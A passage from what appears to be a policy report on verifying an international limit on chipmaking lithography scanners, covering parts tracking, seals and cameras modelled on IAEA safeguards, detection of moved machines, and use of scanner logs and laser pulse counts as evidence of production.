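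Light sources are harder to track. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton make most of the lasers for DUV scanners, so a starting count should be possible. But the laser is a separate unit, and engineers regularly replace its worn parts. Dry 193 nm scanners also use lasers of the same wavelength, so a violator might take one from a machine that the registry doesn't cover.

Stages are more specialised than lasers, but they can also move between machines. ASML buys back outdated models and reuses their modules in newer ones, according to Powers. A stage could therefore legitimately end up in a different model from the one it was built for, and inspectors would need the refurbisher's records to distinguish such reuse from diversion.

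Serial tracking also can't recover parts that went missing before the agreement began, although the balance would give a rough idea of how many there were. It does little once a state has learned to copy a part. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a 15-watt source with 90% domestic components, still years from being viable. If other modules reach a similar domestic share, tracking Western parts will matter mainly for the optics.

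### How aviation tracks used parts

Aviation shows that a resale market can work with this much paperwork. A used aircraft part normally comes with a release certificate, signed by an approved manufacturer or repair shop to confirm its identity and condition. Some parts, such as turbine discs, must be retired after a fixed number of flights. Owners must record how much of that limit each part has reached, and buyers often insist on records going back to the factory. US rules also require anyone who removes such a part to prevent its use beyond the limit. One accepted method is to damage the part so that nobody can install it again.

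Aviation's certificate system can still fail. In 2023 investigators found that AOG Technics, a small London dealer, had sold thousands of engine parts with forged certificates. A Portuguese airline's maintenance division exposed the fraud by asking the manufacturer about a suspicious document. Buyers of scanner parts should therefore check each serial number directly with the registry instead of relying on the seller's certificate.

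Aviation has an advantage that scanner safeguards would lack, because airlines want genuine records. A bad part could bring down an aircraft, and a part without papers is worth much less. A secret fab would willingly buy parts without papers. Certificates would mainly affect honest owners, who would have a financial reason to keep complete records and avoid modules of unknown origin. Dealers would then find it harder to explain why a module had no history, but certificates would not stop a determined buyer.

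### Export rules for used machines

Export controls generally apply to used scanners as well as new ones, but a government's power over a sale depends on where the machine is. Dutch controls apply when a scanner leaves the European Union. After that, a resale is subject to the law of the country where the machine is and to any promise the first buyer made to obtain the Dutch licence. Buyers of many older machines may have made no such promise, since Dutch licensing of the NXT:1980i began only in September 2024.

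US law can require a licence even when a machine is shipped from one foreign country to another (a re-export) or handed to a new user within the same foreign country (a transfer). In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to many foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain chips made with American technology. It exempted shipments from the Netherlands, Japan and some other allies, but not from South Korea. A South Korean dealer would therefore probably need a US licence to sell a used immersion scanner to a Chinese fab.

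Sales within China are the largest gap. US law may forbid a transfer between two Chinese fabs, but the machine never crosses a border, so customs officers cannot stop it.

The rules for parts are looser than those for whole machines. International control lists cover components "specially designed" for a listed machine, and ASML used the same phrase when it denied sending EUV parts to China. Neither the rules nor ASML's denial may cover a sensor or motor that also fits an unrestricted dry scanner.

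### Resale limits, buy-back and witnessed destruction

A treaty could close the gap for domestic sales by making the seller responsible for a scanner until inspectors have seen it at its new site. This would give sellers a strong reason to find out who the real buyer was. The treaty could also require auction sites to include the registry number in each listing and refuse machines without one. These rules don't require a ban on resale. A ban would hurt chipmakers that depend on cheap older equipment and might lead some owners to sell in secret.

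The treaty could also give vendors the first right to buy back any EUV or immersion scanner that an owner wants to sell. ASML already buys older machines and refurbishes them in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. The rule would keep more machines with companies that have good records. But a Chinese fab that can't buy a replacement has little reason to sell, and Beijing would probably object to a rule that sent Chinese production capacity to a Dutch company. If ASML dismantled a machine for parts, it would also need to account for every module it removed, since there would no longer be a whole machine to track.

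Witnessed destruction gives more certainty. Inspectors would match the module numbers to the registry, then watch the owner break the optics, stages and light source. The frame and ordinary parts such as pumps could go to a recycler. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. Under it, American and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. The workload for scanners would be much smaller, at 28 to 46 destructions a year if owners retired 2% of the covered fleet annually.

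Destroying every retired module would be wasteful. Powers notes that refurbished parts keep mature machines running and spare ASML from redesigning technology that is 20 or 30 years old. Owners should therefore be able to keep a module as a declared spare if they store it under seal and inspectors count it along with the scanners. They would have to destroy any module they did not want to store or sell to another registered holder.

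## Seals, cameras and detecting a moved scanner

A state could move a scanner in the months between inspections. The IAEA covers similar gaps with cameras and with seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. In 2025 it verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

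These devices would need few changes to work on a scanner in storage. A scanner in daily use is harder to seal because engineers keep opening it. Inspectors would do better to seal the few parts that are disturbed only when the scanner is moved, and to point cameras at the exits.

### How the seals work

A seal leaves evidence that someone has opened or altered an item, but it does not stop them (Hymel 2014, *Material Sealing and Monitoring*).

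The IAEA has used the same metal seal since the 1960s. In *Small device, big effect*, Wagman describes how an inspector loops a wire around the item, threads it through a brass and copper base, and snaps a cap on top. The inside surfaces carry unique markings, so nobody can swap in a copy. To check the seal, the inspector cuts the wire and takes the wire and seal back to Vienna. A newer version, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, can be checked on site. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it and compares them with new ones on the next visit.

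Fibre-optic seals replace the wire with a bundle of optical fibres. As the inspector closes the COBRA seal, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone through the bundle then makes a pattern that is practically impossible to reproduce. The inspector photographs this pattern for later comparison.

Metal and COBRA seals can show that someone opened an item, but not when. An electronic seal sends pulses of light through a fibre loop at short intervals and records in encrypted memory the time and length of any break, according to Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*. Hymel's requirements for such a seal include a loop of up to 50 metres and a battery life of at least five years. A loop that long could pass through several points on one scanner. The drawbacks are a higher price and occasional maintenance.

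The IAEA is replacing its main electronic seal with a new model, which was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Engineers finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

### How cameras authenticate their images

IAEA cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. Stills save battery power and are quicker to review than film. Software picks out the frames in which something moved, and inspectors compare those with what the operator reported.

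A state might try to edit the pictures or replay old ones. To prevent this, a chip close to the camera's sensor signs each image with a secret key before it leaves the housing. The signature depends on every pixel, so inspectors would notice even a small change, and a signed time stamp exposes old footage. If someone forces the housing open, the camera destroys its keys.

The signature proves which camera took a picture, but not that the scene was real. If someone put a large photograph or a screen in front of the lens, the camera would sign the resulting picture too. A second camera at a different angle makes this trick much harder. Engineers have also proposed putting lights in the scene that only the inspectorate can switch, because a fake image would not respond to them.

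The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems were available more than 99.9% of the time they were needed in the year to June 2025. That figure measures how rarely the devices break down, so it is weak evidence of how well they would resist a determined state.

### Where seals could go on a scanner

The table below is a proposal, and a toolmaker would have to check it against the design of each model.

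| Point on the scanner | How often engineers open it | Suitable device |
|---|---|---|
| Joint between frame and floor | Almost never | Electronic seal with a slack fibre loop |
| Attachment points for lifting gear and transport locks | Only for a move or a major repair | Fibre-optic seal on a cover |
| Mount of the projection optics | Rarely | Fibre-optic seal on the access panel |
| Control cabinet | For repairs and upgrades | Electronic seal that fab staff may open |
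| Stages and light source | Regularly | None; check of serial numbers |
| Wafer and mask ports | Constantly | None |

The points where transport hardware attaches are probably the best place to start putting seals on a scanner. A crew can't safely lift the scanner without fitting that hardware, and the fab has little other reason to touch those points. A broken seal on the control cabinet would be much weaker evidence of a move, since engineers have many innocent reasons to open it.

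Cleanroom rules limit the choice of device. Cutting the stranded wire of a metal seal can shed particles, so seals that inspectors can read in place are better. Adhesives may give off vapours that damage optics. Light with a shorter wavelength than yellow would expose the coating on the wafers, so lithography areas use yellow light and cameras there could not use a white flash.

Vibration also limits how devices can be attached. A scanner sits on supports that isolate it from the floor, because shaking would spoil its alignment. A taut cable between the floor and the isolated part of the machine would carry vibration past those supports, so any loop there needs slack. Heavier devices belong on the outer frame.

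Trade secrets will probably cause more argument than either of these. Operators of enrichment plants rarely allow cameras in their cascade halls, according to *A Radiation-Triggered Surveillance System for UF6 Cylinder Monitoring* (Curtis and Myjak, 2016). Chipmakers are likely to resist cameras in their lithography areas too, because a camera could reveal the layout of the tools and how busy each one is. They might accept cameras that see only the inside of a freight door.

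### Idle machines and machines in daily use

A crated scanner is easy to safeguard. Inspectors check the module numbers, watch the crew close the crates, and then seal each one. The check is essential because an intact seal doesn't show that the modules were in the crate when it was sealed.

The largest EUV machines fill more than 250 crates, so it would be simpler to put the crates in one room and seal the door than to seal each crate. Inspectors could also use the IAEA's laser curtain, which detects anything that enters a defined area, so they don't have to seal each container. By the end of 2024, the agency had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four states. Sealing a scanner that is switched off but still in its bay takes more care, because the owner may have to keep it supplied with clean gas and service it occasionally.

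Enrichment plants move and connect uranium cylinders every day, which makes the cylinders a useful comparison for working scanners. Curtis and Myjak conclude that sealing every cylinder and station at a commercial plant would take a lot of time and require inspectors to be continually present. They recommend cameras instead. But staff walking past motion-triggered cameras produce thousands of files a month, and reviewing them can add a day or more to an inspection.

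One proposal is to trigger the cameras with radiation detectors, because cylinders emit radiation and people don't. Scanners don't emit it either, so a fab would need another trigger. Opening an electronic seal could trigger the cameras, since the IAEA's current models already accept that signal and can save up to eight images from just before it. A freight door or a weight sensor in the floor could also serve as the trigger. Image recognition may reduce the need for triggers. The IAEA has authorised deep-learning software to review camera images at seven Canadian facilities, and reports that it saves inspectors substantial time.

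Some seals would have to come off between inspectors' visits. Sweden faces the same problem with its planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where transport casks will need sealing and unsealing about once a day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) describes sending inspectors each time as an onerous burden on the IAEA and considers letting the operator's staff seal and unseal the casks.

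A fab could follow a similar procedure for its control cabinets. Before a repair, it would file a notice in an electronic "mailbox", a database whose entries nobody can edit later. Enrichment plants already report cylinder movements this way. The engineers would then open the seal, which records the time, and inspectors would later compare the two records. Fab staff should not be allowed to open seals on the frame or the lifting points, because a false repair notice would let them disguise a move as a repair.

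The number of seals would be manageable. Putting four on each of 1,400 to 2,300 scanners would require 5,600 to 9,200 seals. Checking each one every three months would take 22,000 to 37,000 verifications a year, roughly 1 to 1.5 times the IAEA's present workload. Inspectors would already be beside the machines to count them, so checking each seal would add little work.

### What it takes to move a scanner

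Intel has moved an EUV scanner from its development site in Oregon to Fab 34 in Leixlip, Ireland. According to Engineers Ireland, the machine crossed the Atlantic in pieces weighing up to 15 tonnes aboard four Boeing 747 cargo planes, and more than 35 trucks carried it the rest of the way. The scanner has 3,000 cables and 40,000 bolts.

Preparing the new building for the machine took 18 months of design and construction, and getting ready for the scanner's arrival took 20,000 working hours. More than 100 ASML staff then supported the installation. Techzine's *Intel and ASML install first EUV lithography system in Europe* adds that the machine has 700 connection points for electrical, mechanical, chemical and gas supplies, and that the whole system spans four levels of the building, with a crane built in above it.

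Other EUV shipments were on a similar scale. The High NA machine that ASML sent to Intel in Oregon travelled in 43 freight containers, on several cargo planes and then 20 trucks, according to Converge Digest. DHL's *Focus on the details*, from around 2017, says that ASML's largest machines at the time needed 20 trucks and three Boeing cargo aircraft. It also says that ASML partly dismantles each machine after testing and has to protect the components from shocks and extreme temperatures.

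There are no good public figures for moving an immersion scanner. The machine is smaller than an EUV scanner and has a much simpler light source, so it should need far fewer trucks. But its lens is heavy and fragile, and the new site still needs a cleanroom, a stable floor, temperature control and ultrapure water. A state that moved a scanner within its own territory would not need aircraft.

The next table sets out the traces that each stage would leave. The durations are assumptions for an immersion scanner and an experienced crew.

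| Stage | Duration | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the new site | Many months | Construction, power supply, orders for cleanroom equipment |
| Shutdown and disconnection | 1–2 weeks | Broken seals, a gap in the machine's data, capped pipes |
| Cleaning, packing and removal | 1–2 weeks | Lifting gear, large crates, images from exit cameras |
| Transport | Up to 1 week | Trucks with air suspension, road permits, insurance |
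| Reinstallation | 4–6 weeks | Visiting specialists, orders for replacement parts |
| Calibration | 2–4 weeks | Test wafers, purchases of coating chemicals |

Moving a DUV scanner would take two to four months in total, from shutdown to first use. EUV machines would take longer. The first High NA machine took six months to install, though a crew that had done it before would presumably be faster. A rushed crew could save time on calibration if the state tolerated more faulty chips.

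### How long a move could go unnoticed

A violator who knows the inspection schedule would remove the scanner the day after a visit. The estimates below assume that the violator does this, that inspectors notice the scanner is missing at their next visit, and that the scanner takes three months to start operating at its new site.

| Monitoring | Longest delay before discovery | Secret operation before discovery |
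|---|---|---|
| Yearly inspection | 12 months | 9 months |
| Inspection every three months | 3 months | Little or none |
| Monthly inspection | 1 month | None |
| Continuous monitoring, reviewed weekly | About 1 week | None |

Yearly inspection is too slow. In nine months, one immersion scanner could print wafers for about 54,000 AI chips in the low case calculated earlier and 320,000 in the middle case. Inspection every three months is barely adequate on these assumptions, and a crew that finished in six weeks would gain six weeks of operation.

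If inspectors made unannounced visits at random times, averaging four a year, a violator could never be sure that no inspector would come. But any three-month period would still have a 37% chance of passing without a visit, so random visits should supplement the fixed schedule.

Only continuous monitoring is likely to catch a move while it is under way. Disconnecting and packing a scanner take at least two weeks on the estimates above, so a weekly review of seal data could alert inspectors while the crates were still in the building. The fab would have to allow the data to be sent off site. The IAEA already collects data remotely from seals and cameras at many nuclear sites, which also helps it spot failing equipment early. If a fab refused, inspectors would have to collect the data in person, and the delay in detecting a move would rise to the interval between visits.

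### Machine tools that lock after a move

Several makers of computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely, already sell machines that can detect when they have been moved. Japan restricts exports of these tools because they can make parts for missiles and centrifuges.

*For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a customer guide from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association, reproduces a warning plate stating that a machine tool's movement detector will "prohibit machine operation" after excessive vibration or a move. Owners must contact the maker's service office before relocating the machine. Some owners also need consent from Japan's trade ministry, METI, before they move, resell or export it, even if they bought it used.

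Two manufacturers give more detail:

- DMG MORI, a German-Japanese company, fits GPS-based devices to all its machines, according to DMG MORI's *Export Control*. Before installation, export-control staff register the coordinates of the site and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a second GPS reading on arrival, and the two must match before the machine will run. A machine that someone moves without permission stays locked.
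- Yamazaki Mazak of Japan uses a passcode. Any movement trips the detector and the machine won't restart, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* adds that the code changes with each move, and that a Mazak executive expected some customers to be reluctant to buy machines with the device.

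Owners who break their promises risk having their machine locked. JMTBA warns that METI may also block their next purchase of a Japanese machine tool, and that they may lose service on their other machines.

Western machine tools have ended up in Russian arms factories, but that alone doesn't show that the detectors failed. StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants, and that DMG MORI had made more of them than any other company. But 80% of the equipment probably reached Russia before the full-scale invasion of 2022, and DMG MORI had its own factory there.

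Other reports describe smuggling. Moiseienko's *How Banned Japanese CNC Machine Tools Secretly Flow Into Russia’s War Machine* reports that contracts disguised the names of banned products. VSquare, a network of investigative journalists, describes Turkish intermediaries who handle transport, export declarations and payment in roubles. DMG Mori (2024) denied any part in illegal exports but could not rule out that third parties had delivered its machines to Russia. It also said it was expanding its use of relocation devices, which suggests that some of its machines had lacked them.

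There are no public figures on how often the detectors detect a move, how often they lock a machine by mistake, or how many owners have bypassed them. So the precedent shows that manufacturers can sell machines with relocation detectors, but not that the detectors would stop a state. A government with skilled engineers could try to replace the control electronics. It might also take over the maker's local office and whatever the staff there use to unlock machines.

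For scanners, an alarm would be better than a lock. Strong vibration can trip the machine-tool detectors, so an earthquake might lock every scanner in a fab at once. In the middle case used earlier, each day of a false lock would mean about 100 fewer advanced wafers per immersion scanner. A lock would also give whoever held the codes power over another country's chip industry. A battery-powered motion sensor on the frame that recorded and reported a move would provide most of the evidence without these problems. GPS would add little because its signals are weak inside a large concrete building.

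### Portal monitoring at missile factories

Inspectors could watch the exits instead of the machines. The best precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country for 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets went to Magna in Utah.

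The inspectors watched the plant's perimeter and checked any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, so they did not need to see the production lines. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20, so the Americans used X-ray equipment to tell the two apart. Baker lists the INF system among those with no known major failures.

A fab is harder to guard in this way because a scanner normally travels in pieces, whereas a missile stage is one long object that can't be split up. The inspectors would have to choose the smallest part they cared about, probably the projection optics. For an immersion scanner, that means checking every outgoing crate that could hold a one-tonne object 1.2 metres tall. Fabs regularly send out other equipment of that size, and inspectors would need to open or X-ray those crates.

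Resident inspectors would also take too much staff time. Keeping a team of 30 at one site for a year would take 10,950 person-days. In 2023 the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on verification worldwide.

Cameras could do most of the monitoring at fabs. A building usually has only a few routes with the doors, lifts and floor strength to take scanner parts, and inspectors could confirm these from the floor plan. If the covered scanners were in 100 buildings with three such routes each, putting two cameras on each route would take 600 cameras, less than half the number the IAEA already maintains. Resident teams would make more sense at the handful of factories that assemble scanners, where every machine leaving the site should get a registry entry.

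### Finding where a scanner went

Seals and cameras can prove that a scanner has left a building, but not where it is now. The IAEA has the same problem in Iran. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said the first goal of any visit would be to check whether seals were intact and whether material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

Knowing accurately when a scanner left would make the search for it much easier. If a metal seal is found broken at a yearly inspection, investigators have to consider twelve months of traffic. An electronic seal or an exit camera could narrow that to a day, letting them look for satellite images, road permits and freight bookings from that day. Even so, a convoy can travel several hundred kilometres overnight, and satellites may not pass over at the right time.

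A secret fab may be easier to find than the convoy carrying a scanner to it. The fab needs a cleanroom, a large power supply and many other tools, and work on it would have to start long before the scanner arrived. Intelligence agencies might already have a list of suspicious buildings, and an alarm from a declared fab would give them a reason to check those buildings again. They could still miss a small immersion fab inside an existing industrial complex.

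When a move is declared, inspectors can avoid a search by sealing the crates and fitting trackers before departure, then being present when the crew opens the crates. The trackers should report during the journey, so that a diversion sets off an alarm while it is happening rather than weeks later, when the crates fail to arrive.

If a scanner is missing and the state has not declared a move, the treaty should let inspectors report a violation without having to find the machine. It could give the state ten days to present the scanner, with its original module numbers, and treat failure to do so as a breach. If the state claimed a fire or accident had destroyed the machine, inspectors would ask to see the remains of the optics.

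## Scanner data as evidence of use

Seals and cameras could show that a scanner had stayed in its fab, but inspectors would need the scanner's own records to determine how much it had printed there. ASML already collects event logs from thousands of machines in the field and uses them to diagnose faults in near real time, according to TU Eindhoven's *Visual Analysis of equipment failure patterns at ASML*.

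Scanner data could help inspectors check how a declared fab uses its machines. But the fab operates the machines, so it could withhold or alter the records. It would also have good commercial reasons not to share them.

### What a scanner records

A scanner's event log is a time-stamped list of what the machine did. For each wafer, it can include the lot (the wafer's batch), the wafer's number, the mask, the recipe (the fab's settings for that layer) and the dose (the amount of light energy that reaches the coating). The log also covers alarms, repairs and software changes.

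Before exposing a wafer, the scanner measures marks on it to line up the new pattern with the one beneath. The remaining error, called overlay, takes longer to measure, so fabs check it on only some wafers. MathWorks' *ASML Develops Virtual Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning* describes software that estimates overlay for every wafer from the alignment measurements.

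The light source keeps its own records. In a DUV scanner, the source is a pulsed laser. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2012 describes an immersion model that fires up to 6,000 pulses a second. Photonics Online (2015) reports that Cymer's SmartPulse software tracks the laser's performance for each field, which is the area the scanner prints in one sweep. A wafer has about 100 fields. In the figures below, one exposure means one pass of a whole wafer through the scanner.

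| Data | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and software version | The machine exists in its registered configuration | Altered software could report false values |
| Uptime and alarms | When the machine was running, idle or broken | Test work can look like production |
| Wafer and lot identifiers | Which wafers the scanner printed | The fab assigns the identifiers |
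| Mask identifiers | Which product each wafer carried | The fab could relabel a mask |
| Exposures and dose | How much the scanner printed | The operator could delete entries |
| Alignment measurements | A real wafer was on the machine | Software could generate plausible values |
| Light-source pulses | Total use, including exposures missing from the log | The number per wafer varies with the recipe |

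Mask identifiers are the only item in the table that could show what a scanner printed. Each chip design has its own masks, so a log of mask identifiers would show how many wafers were printed for each design. A fab could cheat by putting a phone chip's label on the mask for an AI chip. The false label might cause technical problems, because some masks need their own corrections. Nikon Precision's *Options and Upgrades* lists software that calculates such corrections for a mask's expansion as it heats up. But the fab could copy the AI chip mask's corrections to the false label, so inspectors would still need to examine some masks or finished chips.

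Logs can also contain signs that a scanner has moved, such as a stop of several weeks followed by a long calibration, but a major upgrade could produce the same pattern. Old test results are less useful. HGP Auction's *ASML 1250B Lens Data Performance Summary* covers a used dry scanner whose overlay and stage tests date from January 2005 to September 2012. It shows when the machine was last tested, but it has no recent throughput figure, and someone has questioned the accuracy of one result in a comment beside it.

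Even ASML finds it hard to tell from logs alone what a scanner was doing. Its software sorts the machine's time into standard categories, such as production and downtime, which ASML uses for performance reports and contracts. According to ASML's 2026 job posting *Data Science Internship*, staff must first correct the results by hand, partly because the software misreads some test activity. The reason for a task may appear only in an engineer's logbook, so inspectors would need access to those logbooks as well as the scanner's logs.

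### From the machine to the fab's control system

Sensors in the scanner report to its internal computers, which write the machine log. The scanner also sends selected data to the host, the fab's central control system. The messages follow standards from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| E5 (SECS-II) | Content of the messages |
| E37 (HSMS) | Sending the messages over an ordinary computer network |
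| E30 (GEM) | The basic functions that every machine should offer the host |
| E40 | Processing jobs, including recipes and lists of material |
| E87 | The carriers that bring wafers to the machine |
| E90 | The location and status of individual wafers |

SEMI (2024) divides the notifications that a machine sends under GEM into three types. A collection event reports that something happened, such as the end of an exposure. An alarm reports a fault. A trace report gives readings, such as a temperature, at regular intervals.

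The fab's host computer decides which events and alarms the machine reports, according to PDF Solutions' *SEMI E30*, so the fab's records contain only what its engineers chose to collect. The host can also ask the machine for a list of everything it can report. Inspectors should request this list and then specify the events they need. They would have to do this for each model, because GEM interfaces usually differ between models.

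The records can also be wrong without any cheating. Some values are valid only when the machine reports them with a particular event. SEMI has found that fabs sometimes attach such a value to the wrong event, which has caused many automation errors. An inspector might then read an old wafer number as the current one.

SEMI's newer data-acquisition standards, including E134, let programs other than the host request data. On scanners that support them, an inspectorate's computer could collect data directly, so the fab could not filter it through the host. The connection would need better protection. Cimetrix, which makes connectivity software, has described a SEMI task force as still debating which secure protocol to add to GEM.

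### What leaves the fab

ASML has used secureWISE to reach its machines remotely since 2005. *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), a presentation by an ASML engineer, says that the system supports all of the company's equipment. ASML can download files on a schedule, monitor performance automatically and view a machine's screen. It can also send authorised commands, which is relevant to reports of remote shut-off. The amount of machine data has tripled in ten years.

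The connection runs through a server at the fab. PDF Solutions, the American company that sells the system, describes in *secureWISE* how the server checks each user's identity and permissions, scans files for viruses and logs every transfer. Data then travels over a private network under two layers of encryption. PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Data Sheet* says that nearly all production fabs using 300 mm wafers are connected, though this does not mean that every scanner in those fabs sends data.

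Fabs decide what the vendor may see. According to PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*, the server's settings specify which files and folders a vendor can access, and can let it collect logs from its tools every day. The fab also controls access to recipes and process data, and its operator must approve any remote operation of a machine by an ASML engineer. So performance logs normally leave a connected fab, while recipes and control of the machine stay with the fab unless it agrees otherwise. The exact list of files shared depends on ASML's arrangements with each customer.

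Two ASML projects suggest that the company has incomplete information about its customers' fabs. ASML (2024) advertised a *Data Science Internship* whose possible topics included working out missing details of its customers' chips. A 2025 posting with the same title described a project to find a way to recognise "unregistered or unknown" wafer tables from machine data. A wafer table holds the wafer in place during exposure, and it wears out.

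Older machines can be harder for ASML to monitor. *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems* (Nijenhuis, 2025) reports that owners of dry XT scanners may buy wafer tables from other suppliers or skip ASML's standard procedure when fitting them, which leaves ASML with little evidence of the swap. Nijenhuis had only 64 confirmed swaps to use in building a better detection method. Inspectors should therefore not assume that the vendor knows about every part in a connected machine.

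### Comparing exposures, pulses and wafers

To use exposure counts in place of a material balance, inspectors would compare the scanners' total with the number that the fab's output should have required:

expected exposures = finished wafers × exposures per wafer + scrap + rework + tests

Scrap here means exposures on wafers that the fab discarded partway through production, and rework means exposures it repeated after stripping a faulty coating. The formula also assumes that the number of part-finished wafers stays constant. If it changes, inspectors would have to count these wafers at the start and end of the month.

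In the example below, a fab with ten immersion scanners declares 30,000 finished wafers in a month, each with 40 immersion exposures. This matches the middle case for throughput used earlier. The other rates are assumptions. Scrapped wafers are 1%, 2% or 3% of the declared number, and each has had half of the 40 exposures. Rework adds 1%, 3% or 5% to the exposures on finished wafers, and test wafers add 1%, 2% or 3%.

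If a wafer has 100 fields and each field takes 300 laser pulses, each wafer exposure takes 30,000 pulses. At 6,000 pulses a second, the laser would fire for five of the 13 seconds that the scanner spends on each wafer. Calibration without a wafer adds 1%, 3% or 5% to the number of pulses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures on finished wafers | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
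| Scrap | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Rework | 12,000 | 36,000 | 60,000 |
| Test wafers | 12,000 | 24,000 | 36,000 |
| Expected exposures | 1,230,000 | 1,272,000 | 1,314,000 |
| Pulses for these exposures | 36.9 billion | 38.2 billion | 39.4 billion |
| Calibration pulses | 0.4 billion | 1.1 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Expected pulses | 37.3 billion | 39.3 billion | 41.4 billion |

If inspectors accepted any total between the low and high cases, a very efficient fab could hide 84,000 exposures a month, enough for 2,100 extra wafers, or about 25,000 AI chips in the middle case. Baker's example of a violation starts at 10,000 chips, so a general allowance for rework and tests would be too loose.

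The fab should instead list each repeated exposure and test wafer, with the wafer's identifier and the reason. SEMI has considered adding a "reworked" state to E90, its standard for tracking individual wafers, which would help. To keep the fab from describing AI wafers as tests, inspectors could pick some of the listed wafers and ask to see them or the records of their destruction.

If these lists left only 0.25% of exposures unexplained, the fab could still hide about 80 wafers a month, enough for roughly 950 AI chips. That would be more than 11,000 chips a year, so inspectors should also add up the unexplained exposures over time. Steady cheating would accumulate in that total, while honest errors should partly cancel out.

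The pulse count is most useful for finding exposures that the fab has deleted from the log. If the fab made 1,000 extra wafers and deleted their 40,000 exposures, the log would look normal, but the laser would have fired 1.2 billion pulses with no matching exposures in the log. This is 3% of the total, so inspectors could miss it if they relied on an average of 30,000 pulses per exposure. They should calculate the expected pulses for each exposure from its recorded dose and field layout, then compare the sum with the laser's counter.

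### Whether inspectors could trust the records

The simplest way to hide production is to disconnect a scanner from the network. This would leave a gap in the data, but gaps also have innocent causes. ASML's *Business Engineering*, another job posting, mentions gaps in timestamps and inconsistent logging in repair data from the company's EUV factory. A pulse counter would help because it keeps a running total, like a car's odometer. If the total rose by four billion pulses during a month when the fab said the scanner was broken, that would show the scanner had been used.

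Editing the log would be harder to detect. Daily transfers to the vendor would help, since the fab would have to change the entries before the vendor copied them. If the vendor also published a daily hash of the logs, neither side could rewrite them later without being detected. The treaty should also require a minimum storage period, because some fabs use secureWISE to move files off a tool and erase them before its disk fills up.

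@lithos_graphein claims that fabs cannot see the data their scanners generate. If so, selective forgery would be harder, because a fab might struggle to edit data it can't read. The fab could still delete whole files, and a state could assign skilled engineers to decode the format.

Forged entries would also have to agree with the laser's records, the alignment measurements and the fab's wafer tracking. Software might catch careless forgeries. Shi (2019), in *Anomaly detection and diagnosis in ASML event log using attentional LSTM network*, trained a neural network on logs from successful tests of ASML equipment to flag unusual sequences of events. But Shi was looking for faults, and a forger could copy a normal day's log and change the dates and wafer numbers.

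A state that had moved a scanner might keep sending data from a simulator. Physical counts every three months would limit how long this could work. Between visits, inspectors could tell the fab to run a test with randomly chosen settings and return the results within minutes. They might also learn to recognise individual machines from small peculiarities in their data. ASML's project on wafer tables had a similar aim, but the posting about it describes only the plan.

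### Signed logs and independent meters

Inspectors could protect the data by having the scanner sign it or by measuring the machine's activity separately. They could also compare the records with the parts the scanner used up.

| Method | What exists | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Signed logs | Digital signatures, which IAEA cameras already use | Confirmation of what each scanner model supports, and protected keys where they are missing |
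| Power meter | Ordinary industrial meters | A tamper-resistant housing and a model linking power to exposures |
| Pulse meter | Counters and monitoring in the light source | A separate sensor that the operator and vendor cannot adjust |
| Consumed parts | Vendors' records of sales and returns | Reliable lifetimes for each part, and records from other suppliers |

With signed logs, a chip inside the scanner would sign each entry as the machine created it, so changing or removing an entry later would break the sequence. Toolmakers would have to say which models already do this. Older machines might need a new control computer, and their owners would worry about the downtime. As with signed camera images, an engineer could still feed a sensor a false signal.

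Commercial pressure may lead toolmakers to build some of what inspectors would need. SEMI's E187 standard covers malware scans and security settings before a machine leaves the factory, according to DigiKey's *Current Security Challenges in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Effective Countermeasures*. SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* argues that chipmakers increasingly expect evidence that equipment stays secure throughout its life. A machine that could give its owner this evidence might also give it to inspectors.

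An independent meter would remain useful even if the scanner's software reported false data. Baker proposes instruments on chipmaking machines or their power systems but does not give a design. A power meter is the easiest option because it can sit outside the scanner. It would probably show whether a scanner was printing, idle or off. It would count exposures less precisely, since pumps and cooling systems use power even when the machine is idle.

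A pulse meter would be more precise. In a DUV scanner, the laser is a separate unit, so inspectors could put a small light sensor beside the beam path or an electrical sensor on the laser's power supply. By 2012, Cymer monitored its lasers continuously and offered service contracts whose cost rose with the number of pulses. Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse laserlife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* shows that these contracts were common. Pulse counting is therefore an established commercial practice, but the counter belongs to the vendor, so a safeguards meter would need its own sensor, memory and seal. The toolmaker would also have to confirm that the meter did not disturb the beam.

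EUV scanners would need a different meter, because their tin plasma forms inside a vacuum chamber that connects directly to the scanner. A sensor there would face tin debris and could contaminate the optics. Measuring the carbon dioxide laser that heats the tin, which is outside the chamber, would be safer.

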